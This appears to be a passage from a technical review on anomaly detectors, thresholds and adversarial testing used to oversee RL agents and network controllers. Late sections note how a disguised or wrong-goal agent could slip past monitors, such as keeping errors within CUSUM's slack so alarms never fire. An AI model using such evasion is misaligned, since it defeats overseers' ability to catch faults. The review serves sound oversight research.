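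All the detectors ran under the same rules on four public datasets and were compared by average precision, which is 1 if every attack scores higher than every harmless connection. GIDS-Lite came first on two datasets, with 0.980 and 0.993. The 0.993 means little because attacks made up 97.6% of the test data in that dataset, so random scores would have achieved about 0.976. A different detector came first on each of the other two datasets, one with 0.915 against GIDS-Lite's 0.322 and the other with 0.620 against its 0.510. GIDS-Lite took 107 seconds to run, while the slowest detector, Pikachu, took 17 hours.

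The results were much worse when Zhao and Hassan limited false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, GIDS-Lite caught 94% of the attacks on one dataset, 62% on another, 9% on a third and none on the dataset where it had scored 0.993. At 0.1%, it caught 34% on one dataset and less than 4% on each of the others. On a network with 10 million harmless flows a day, even a 0.1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

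The detectors were also slow because they collect events into batches before scoring them. None of the detector-dataset combinations that Zhao and Hassan replayed could raise an alarm as the events arrived, and the median wait was 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for investigating an intrusion afterwards, but a robot that receives 50 commands a second would have carried out 120,000 of them in that time.

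Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from users of two commercial security services. The detectors read each computer's own logs of events such as a program opening a file or contacting an address. The researchers measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The detectors averaged 61% on a real attack that hijacked cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency and 57% on a real data theft.

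One detector, Nodlink, scored above 92% on both attacks. On the mining attack it caught 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. Another detector, Orthrus, raised only nine false alarms on the same attack but found just nine of the 31,729 malicious items. An overseer who looked only at the false-positive rate would have preferred Orthrus.

Xiao and colleagues also followed a computer on which unfamiliar programs and file names appeared every day. Although there was no attack, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23%. Some alarms came from rare activity already in the training data, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading a large number of images during an online meeting.

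Xiao and colleagues grouped alarms about processes with similar activity and treated the frequent ones as harmless. This cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% and reduced the analysts' work by two thirds. But an attack that repeats often could look harmless for the same reason. They leave the problem of removing false alarms without losing real ones to future research.

### How tests flatter detectors

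Many studies report near-perfect results despite this poor performance, partly because of how researchers split their data. A single attack can generate thousands of nearly identical flows. If a researcher shuffles all the flows and sets aside 30% for testing, the training data will contain close copies of the test flows.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how the split between training and test data affects classifiers' scores on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset. With a random split, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.997. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns, so that no flow from a test attack appeared in training, the best score fell to 0.596, and that classifier missed more than half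 of the attack flows.

Besides the problem with the split, the dataset contained mislabelled and badly divided flows. On a corrected version, the best score under the stricter test was 0.949. Classifiers still did worse on a different network. Those trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on a similar dataset from the following year scored at most 0.776, and those trained on the later dataset and tested on CIC-IDS2017 scored at most 0.459.

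Even 0.949 would poorly predict what an operator would see. About 24% of the flows in the corrected dataset were attacks, and 98.9% of the best classifier's alarms were real, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3%. On the network with 100 harmful flows among 10 million, the same classifier would raise about 30,000 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 330 would be real.

Campos tested classifiers trained on labelled attacks, but tests of anomaly detectors have problems too. Pikachu's developers originally set its alarm threshold using the same labelled data they then tested it on. An operator can't do that, because tomorrow's traffic has no labels yet. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold on earlier data instead, Pikachu went from detecting 59.6% of the attack campaigns in one dataset to detecting none. Another detector, Euler, sets its threshold from a random sample.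 Its detection rate on one dataset varied by 70 percentage points across ten runs that differed only in their random choices.

### Exceptions that stay in place

Analysts who get too many false alarms from a rule often add an exception to it. In one case that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe, a rule for detecting the deletion of important scheduled tasks raised an alarm whenever Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself. A maintainer added an exception to stop those alarms. This was reasonable, but the rule doesn't specify when anyone should reconsider the exception.

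Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular attack technique, although there were only 71 such cases. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that alarms prompt people to review a rule, and that an exception prevents those alarms.

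These were handwritten rules in a shared collection, and one company's rules might change differently. The counts come from a program that compares versions of each rule. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 83% of the changes it had counted as new exceptions were in fact new exceptions. Errors on that scale could not explain a ratio of more than five to one. The study did not test anomaly detectors, but a detector can accumulate similar blind spots if its operators keep raising thresholds or adding troublesome cases to its model of normal.

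### What carries over to a known AI agent

None of these studies monitored a known AI agent, so most lessons for agents are inferences. But Bayes' rule applies to detectors fitted to an agent's trajectories just as it does to those for network flows, so the false-alarm arithmetic is the same. Scoring every action separately, such as each of the robot arm's 50 commands a second, could produce far more false alarms than a person can check, even from a single agent.

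In other ways, the agent's operator is better placed than a network defender. The defender has to model thousands of people and devices at once, while the operator knows the agent's task and version and can separate its traffic from everyone else's by giving it its own network address. This knowledge probably helps. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reports that in a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, familiarity with the specific network improved people's decisions about alarms more than general expertise did. But identifying traffic as the agent's doesn't show whether it was harmful, so someone still has to decide that.

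The operator can also record every observation and output and then replay a suspicious decision. This requires a saved copy of the policy and of any random numbers it used. If the replayed output differs from the recorded one, something other than the policy may have changed the command or the log. If the two outputs match, an analyst can alter one feature of the observation at a time to find which ones led to the output. A defender can't rerun an employee's decision like this. Replay should make each alarm quicker to investigate, though it would not reduce the number of alarms.

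Collecting clean examples of normal behaviour should be easier too. In the data-theft case that Xiao and colleagues studied, the attacker was in the computer before the detector was installed, so the training data included the attacker's activity. An agent's operator can collect examples from controlled test runs instead. This keeps out an intruder's activity, but not the effects of a fault that the policy has had from the start. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of every training level, so a detector fitted to those runs would have treated this habit as normal, even though it later made the agent miss the coin.

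When an operator retrains a policy, the new version may behave differently in the same conditions without being any worse, and a detector fitted to the old version would then raise false alarms. The nearest evidence comes from moving detectors between computers. When Xiao and colleagues trained their detectors on one Windows computer and tested them on another, the average score fell from 87% to 60%. With training data from a Linux computer, it fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Two versions of the same policy might differ much less than two computers do, but the operator can't know without testing the new version.

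Refitting the detector after each update would reduce false alarms, but it could also teach the detector to treat new faults as normal. Before refitting, the operator could run the old and new versions of the agent on the same recorded situations and have people examine where their behavior differs. Exceptions written for one version could expire when that version is replaced. The operator would also need to test the refitted detector without repeating the mistakes in intrusion research. Consecutive steps of a faulty run are nearly identical, so they should all go into either the training data or the test data.

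An adversary, or an agent that disguises its behaviour, can imitate normal traffic, so a low anomaly score does not prove that the traffic is harmless. However, the operator also knows what the agent is for and can set rules based on that. If a controller only needs to contact a short list of computers, a firewall can block its attempts to contact any others, whatever their anomaly scores.

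## Detecting abnormal trajectories while the agent runs

An agent's operator can fit a detector to the agent's trajectories and run it alongside the agent, so that a person or a backup controller can take over when something goes wrong. Such a detector has to account for an RL agent's actions because they help produce its next observation. By contrast, a program that labels photographs has no influence over which photograph comes next, so a detector can judge each one separately.

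Suppose a lander is falling at a speed of 0.50, fires its main engine, and is still falling at 0.50 one step later. Both speeds are normal, so a detector can tell that the engine did nothing only if it also considers the action. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, designed some of the first tests for this kind of change, where the environment starts responding differently than it did in training. The policy's reactions to a fault can also lead it into situations it never met in training, so a detector that missed the fault may detect its consequences much later.

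### Three ways to score a step

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the normal average, allowing for the way the readings usually vary together:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(x_t - \mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of readings at step $t$ and $\mu$ is their average in normal runs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each reading varies and which ones rise and fall together, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose a lander's tilt and sideways speed have a correlation of 0.9 in normal runs. Ignoring the correction, the score is about 4 if both are two standard deviations above average, but about 80 if the tilt is two above and the speed two below, although each reading is equally far from its own average in both cases.

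This catches odd combinations of readings, but the lander with the dead engine could still get a low score. Catching that fault takes a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Tom Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several neural networks to do this on normal runs. Each network gives a range of likely next states. The detector draws several predictions from each network and keeps the smallest squared error:

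$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\right\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is the $k$-th prediction from network $m$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the observed next state. If the closest prediction for the falling lander had a speed of 0.45 and matched every other reading, the score would be $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. Whether that is high depends on the errors in normal runs.

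Small errors can also matter if they persist. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

The quantity $e_t$ can be any measure of error, including PEDM's, and $\nu$ is its average in normal runs. The slack $k$ stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Suppose the reference mean is 1.0, the slack is 0.2, and the errors at four successive steps are 1.1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The first step contributes 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the score stays at 0. It then rises to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, crossing a threshold of 1.0 at the fourth step. A single error of 2.0 would raise the score only to 0.8, and the score would then fall by 0.2 a step if the errors returned to the mean.

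### Eight detectors on one lander

For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested these three detectors and five others on a single trained LunarLander policy. One of the others summarises the last few readings with time-series features such as averages, ranges and slopes. Another, kernel density estimation (KDE), measures how common similar states were in normal runs. The researchers ran 20 episodes with each of nine kinds of fault. Each episode had up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it. Five of the faults were added to the recorded observations after the flight. The other four happened during the flight, so the policy reacted to their effects.

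The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Detector scores often rise during a normal flight, which can make a useless detector look good. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run that began from the same random seed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 without this correction and 0.539 with it.

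PEDM ranked best overall, with an average AUROC of 0.874, but took an average of 271.9 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. (Episodes with no alarm counted as 334.) Time-series features scored slightly lower, at 0.839, and took 49.2 steps. The best detector varied with the fault:

| Fault | Detector with the highest AUROC | AUROC | Average steps to its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
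| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | KDE | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Jammed engine | KDE | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements growing gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

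Corrupted readings were easy to detect, but changes in how the lander responded were much harder. PEDM never raised an alarm before the end of a run on the fault that depended on the main engine, where a detector that uses the action should have had the greatest advantage. The labels may partly explain the low score, because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, including steps when the main engine was off and the lander moved normally.

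PEDM also detected the larger fault better than the smaller one. Its AUROC was 0.927 when every movement became 2.2 times as large, but 0.608 when movements grew by only 15%.

When the engine jammed, KDE flagged the lander's states as unusual, but it could not identify the cause. It used only the states, so it could not compare the policy's commands with what the engine did, and unusual states can have many causes.

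### Why the best-ranked detector was so slow

PEDM's delay came mostly from its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set it at the highest score from held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. PEDM's scores rose after a fault, but they often stayed below the threshold until late in the run.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a later study, used the 95th percentile for PEDM as well. PEDM then took an average of 12.5 steps to raise an alarm, although this average covered only four of the nine faults and included five other environments. It also raised false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or 25 in a 500-step run. At that rate, the delay is weak evidence that PEDM detects faults quickly, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps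 would take only about 20 steps to raise one after a fault. As in network security, most alarms would be false if faults were rare.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fed PEDM's errors into CUSUM, and the results again show that good ranking does not guarantee fast detection. In CartPole, the combination caught severe faults within three steps on average, but took between 76 and 200 to catch minor versions of the same faults. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on four severe faults, yet the combination took more than 190 steps to catch three of them.

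An overseer choosing a detector needs to know its delay and false-positive rate at the same threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, a threshold low enough for PEDM to catch 95% of faulty steps would also have flagged 38% of normal ones on average.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a more principled way to choose a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for detecting outliers. Suppose an overseer has 99 normal runs that the detector didn't train on, gives each run one score, and will accept false alarms on 5% of normal runs. The overseer sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 95th. In general, with $n$ scores and a permitted false-positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and a new normal run has a score $S$ for which

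$$P(S > q) \le \alpha$$

If the new run is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so a normal run has a 5% chance of exceeding it. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

Consecutive steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each state leads to the next. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore treats each run as one case and uses the largest error in it. The guarantee then covers false alarms per run, which is more useful to an overseer than a rate per step. This requires many runs. With 30 runs, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only that at most one normal run in 31 will raise an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026),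 which monitors VLA models, also bounds false alarms per run but lets the threshold change during a task, since normal scores change too.

The runs must also come from the same policy in the same conditions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how exchangeability fails when a monitor takes its scores from a model that is still adapting. One response is to adjust the threshold as new scores arrive, as in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026). This should help with harmless drift, but a slowly developing fault could shift the threshold too.

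Even when every assumption holds, the standard guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any particular share of faults, because the normal runs contain no information about how faulty runs will score.

### A claim to guarantee detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, 2025) make the stronger claim that their method guarantees a detection rate. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, on the policy's normal transitions. Each network compresses the next state and then reconstructs it, using the current state as a guide. Transitions common in training should produce small reconstruction errors.

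The method then collects errors from further normal transitions and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, such as 0.05, the threshold is the error 5% of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition as abnormal if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, or 95% in this example.

That conclusion assumes that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones do. This is plausible for many faults but can fail. For example, a lander whose engines have all died falls along a simple path, which may be easier to reconstruct than a controlled descent. Requiring all five networks to agree also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75%, because each network could miss a different 5% of abnormal transitions.

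The threshold is also very low. Only 5% of normal errors fall below it, so a single network would flag about 95% of normal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false positives.

The evaluation used four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had random changes to the actions or to physical properties such as gravity. On LunarLander, the method's AUROC for detecting these changes was 0.762, compared with 0.648 for PEDM, and on the other tasks it was between 0.733 and 0.814. These results support using the method to rank transitions, but they don't test the guarantee, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

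Another advantage over PEDM is that the method is also meant to recognise states the agent rarely met in training, even if the environment hasn't changed. On LunarLander, its AUROC for such states was 0.852.

### How much complexity helps

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, did away with the dynamics model. Their detector looks at the last ten values of each reading and calculates two features. One is the average, which changes if the reading drifts. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

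$$k_t = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_t}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. A jerky signal gives a lower similarity than a smooth one. For each reading, an isolation forest turns the two features into an anomaly score. The forest is a set of random decision trees that gives high scores to points that are easy to separate from the rest. DEEDEE then averages the scores across the readings.

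An earlier detector, DEXTER, used 794 features for each reading. DEEDEE needed about 600 times less computation and trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM. It beat PEDM in 11 of 12 tests where the noise in the observations depended on earlier noise, and in all 12 where such noise changed the environment's behaviour.

However, PEDM was much better at detecting severe faults on the Reacher arm. When the arm's actions were severely noisy, PEDM scored 0.99 and DEEDEE scored 0.65. DEEDEE doesn't use the actions, so it can't check whether a movement was the right response to a command.

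The later study by Mittag and colleagues tried a more elaborate use of actions. It covered 15 detectors (DEEDEE was not among them) and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The new detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. It compares the two probabilities:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

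ACTI takes the difference between the probabilities that the forward model, $q_f$, and the backward model, $q_r$, assign to a transition. It measures how far this difference is from its normal value at the same point in a run, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. Some transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and the subtraction was meant to cancel out that shared difficulty and leave the signs of a real fault.

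ACTI had the highest AUROC, 0.958 against PEDM's 0.917, and scored each transition about 127 times faster. A version with only the forward model, without the backward one, did just as well on AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend this simpler version. Most of the improvement came from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.040, while comparing each score with the normal value for that time step added 0.009. The time-step comparison suits tasks that always start the same way and may be harder to apply to a network controller that runs continuously.

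Knowing the action also helped less than the example of the lander with the dead engine might suggest. It raised AUROC by only 0.010 and cut the delay by about six steps. An early trial with one policy and no matching of time steps had shown an apparent gain of 0.09. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies nearly always took the same action in a given state, so the action added little information beyond the state. The main comparison also used only the four faults that they could control reliably in every environment, and three of those corrupted the observations without changing how the environment responded to actions.

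### Predicting a violation

The detectors above measure how unusual a trajectory is, so someone still has to decide whether it is dangerous. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts whether a run will end in a specific safety violation, such as a collision.

SMARLA rounds the agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward) and groups states whose rounded Q-values all match. In the CartPole test, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups. SMARLA describes each run by the groups the agent has visited so far. It trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on past runs labeled "safe" or "unsafe". At each step of a new run, the forest estimates the probability of a safety violation. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

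Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three tasks:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left before the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

SMARLA usually gave plenty of warning in the first two tasks, which have simple physics and a single kind of violation. In the driving task, where the agent could see only nearby traffic, SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones. An average warning of three steps may also be too short for a safe response.

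The approach needs examples of failure, and the training data for the driving task included 222 unsafe runs. Such runs are easy to collect in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous to collect with a real vehicle. SMARLA also works only with agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and can supply Q-values. When a group of states was not in its training data, SMARLA can stop the agent or ignore the group. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored such groups because they were rare in the tests. That choice would be risky after a change in the environment, when unfamiliar states might be the first sign of trouble.

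### What each kind of failure would trigger

These detectors are best suited to detecting changes in the environment, but delayed readings, one such change, remain hard to detect. On LunarLander, ACTI's AUROC for delayed readings was only about 0.68, similar to PEDM's in the earlier benchmark.

Incompetence in familiar conditions is harder for these detectors to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to separate several causes of error. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the training images may contain too few examples. The car's model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it, even with adequate data. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging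 the Chinese sign, but the sign that the model failed to learn would look familiar. Similarly, Sage performs poorly on links with intermittent packet loss, but if the detector's normal data included such links, Sage's sharp cuts in sending rate would look normal. SMARLA could in principle learn to predict such failures, but only if someone had recognised and labelled them first.

A competent agent pursuing the wrong goal in familiar conditions may not trigger an alarm. PEDM takes the agent's action as given and checks only whether the environment responded as expected. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, its jumps and landings still followed the game's usual physics. A detector that looked at the whole image might have noticed the coin's unusual position, but that would only show that the level had changed, not that the agent had the wrong goal. The CoinRun critic's estimates of future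 reward were much the same with or without a coin in view, so a monitor that relied on similar estimates, as SMARLA does, would get little information from them.

Neither of the studies by Mittag and colleagues tested faults involving a wrong goal or deliberate disguise, so their AUROC figures don't measure how well the detectors would catch either. Disguise is likely to be the hardest case, because the agent would be trying to keep its score low. Detectors that read the agent's internal activity might still find a difference. CUSUM makes evasion somewhat harder because small deviations add up, but an agent can still keep its deviations within the slack. With the reference mean of 1.0 and slack of 0.2 in the earlier example, an agent could cause an error of 1.2 at every step and the score would stay at zero.

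## Searching for failures and proving properties before deployment

A detector that monitors a running agent can raise an alarm only once something has begun to go wrong. Before deployment, an overseer can look for conditions that make the policy fail, or try to prove that it can't fail in a particular way. Developers more often run the policy on ordinary cases and report its average reward, which is weak evidence of safety.

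### What an average reward leaves out

Suppose a LunarLander policy scores 230 points in 99 attempts out of 100 and crashes in the other, scoring −100. Its average is about 227, so the crashes barely lower it. A test of 30 attempts would have a 74% chance of missing them altogether.

The reward may also omit something the overseer cares about. In the simulations that Bates and colleagues used to test cyber-defence agents, the reward does not count any computer that an intruder takes over and loses within one step. They therefore counted compromised computers both during and at the end of each step and kept the higher number. They also measured the worst 5% of results and how much results varied between training runs, and tested whether it mattered if the attacker or the defender moved first.

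They trained agents 25 times on each of several reward functions and ran every trained policy for 1,000 episodes. Some rewards were dense, with separate penalties for many events and actions, while others were sparse, such as one point for every step with no compromised computers. In Yawning Titan, a simple simulator with networks of 2 to 50 computers, agents trained on the best sparse reward left an average of 2.0 computers compromised, compared with 6.2 for agents trained on the most complex dense reward.

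The order of moves made a large difference. On the 50-computer network, agents trained on one of the sparse rewards averaged 0.9 compromised computers when the attacker always moved first. The average was 27 when Bates and colleagues trained and tested agents with a randomised order, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row.

The ranking of agents by average result could also reverse in the worst cases. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE 2 simulation, agents trained on a sparse reward averaged 1.29 compromised computers and agents trained on the standard reward averaged 1.41. But in the worst 5% of results, the sparse-reward agents had 3.11 and the standard ones 2.02. The sparse-reward agents kept the attacker out of the more important parts of the network far more often, but the attacker disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode against them, compared with 0.03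 against the standard agents. An overseer who cared most about that server might reasonably choose the standard agents, despite their higher average number of compromised computers.

These measurements need a simulator's complete record of events, which nobody has for a real network. The simulated attackers also followed fixed strategies, so even the worst 5% of results shows only how much damage can occur by chance. An attacker that adapted to the defender could do more.

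### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The best-known search for such an adaptive attacker was in the game of Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network that learned by playing against itself with a search that looks ahead from the current position.

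Their opponent, called the adversary, played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas Go programs normally assume that the other player chooses moves the same way they do. The adversary could query the network about any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones that searched further ahead.

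The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time.

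The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting a mistake that KataGo's training had never corrected, probably because KataGo usually played against a copy of itself with the same weakness. Human experts learned the ring attack from the game records and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Adversarial search is useful to an overseer even when the policy is unreadable, because it produces a concrete failure that people can replay and study.

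Later defences made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and these versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against these versions and against two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training that alternated between attacker and defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

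| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so a test that used only those would have made it look safe. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation, although its win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people found them no harder to defend against than the original. One attack instead led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason,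 and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against a known attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the nine-round defender. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

Later research on other games and tasks also suggests that an attack should be built for the policy being tested. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for a card game, Legends of Code and Magic, were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 differently configured attackers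 and found that the strongest attackers against one defence were often not the strongest against another. Training an opponent for every policy takes a lot of compute, so *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes MADRID, a method that uses less by searching directly for situations that an agent handles badly instead of training an opponent.

### Searching for avoidable failures

A network controller usually has no opponent, but a search program can play a similar role by choosing the network's conditions. If the program simply looked for the lowest reward, it would tend to find outages in which every controller fails. Hè and colleagues built a system called REGUARD that looks for high regret instead:

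$$R(e) = J(\pi_e^{*};e) - J(\pi;e)$$

Here $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J(\pi;e)$ is the expected total reward of the controller $\pi$ under those conditions, and $\pi_e^{*}$ is the reference policy that does best under them. If an outage limits the best reference to 5 points and the controller gets 4, the regret is 1. If the reference gets 90 points on a difficult but usable link and the controller gets 30, the regret is 60. The search should rank the second case higher.

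REGUARD's outer level is an RL agent that sets the conditions one interval at a time, within limits chosen by the operator, such as a maximum loss rate. Its inner level runs the controller and the reference policies under identical conditions. The outer agent's reward is the gap between their results. For Sage, the references are the established congestion controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each controller runs on its own emulated link so that its packets can't affect the others' results.

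Hè and colleagues tested Sage; Pensieve, a video-streaming controller; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. In the conditions that REGUARD found, Sage lost an average of 63.8% of achievable performance and Park lost 43.5%, compared with 1.7% and 0.3% on ordinary traffic. Pensieve's performance gap was more than 5,000 times as large in those conditions as on ordinary traffic (4.84 against 1.09 on a logarithmic scale).

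Part of the gap between Pensieve and its reference policy may be unavoidable in practice. The reference policy tries every combination of video qualities over the next few segments using the bandwidth that the search has set for them, but a real controller can't know future bandwidth. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which conditions the operator counts as realistic. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested video at 4,300 kilobits per second on a link carrying about 1 kilobit per second, which is close to an outage.

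The comparisons also showed how the controllers failed. Sage's 94% shortfall against BBR came from overreacting to occasional packet loss. In another case, after the link's capacity dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11 and took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier level. BBR did so in a twentieth of a second. In one test, Park sent 97% of very small jobs to slow servers while fast servers sat idle.

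### Turning failures into rules

REGUARD uses the same comparisons to correct the controller. It labels the controller's decision as too aggressive or too cautious wherever the regret is large and the reference did better. A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of readings that predict each label, with the readings expressed relative to normal traffic, such as "in the top 5%". For example, one rule for Sage makes the system send a little faster than Sage proposes when packet loss has just surged but delay is low and the delivery rate has fallen into the bottom 10%. When no rule applies, Sage's action goes through unchanged. The rules describe only the situations where the controller needs correcting, while a surrogate model would have to imitate everything the controller does.

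On test cases of the same kind, the first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's gap, 80% of Sage's and 79% of Park's. Performance on ordinary traffic improved slightly too. Retraining the controllers on difficult cases often worsened their performance on ordinary traffic, and increased Sage's gap there by up to 15 times.

A harder test is to search again with the rules in place. The average gap that REGUARD could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round of new rules, and to 3.8% after two. A third round made almost no difference. But each round used the same search method, and the experience with KataGo suggests that this may be too easy a test. The nine-round defender held up well against the attackers it had trained with, but not against one that Tseng and colleagues trained separately. Hè and colleagues also tested the protected controllers on difficult conditions produced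 by other methods, with good results, but a new search using a different method, aimed at the protected Sage, would be stronger evidence.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Hè and colleagues prove that the conditions REGUARD returns, written $\tilde{e}$, satisfy

$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^{*})$$

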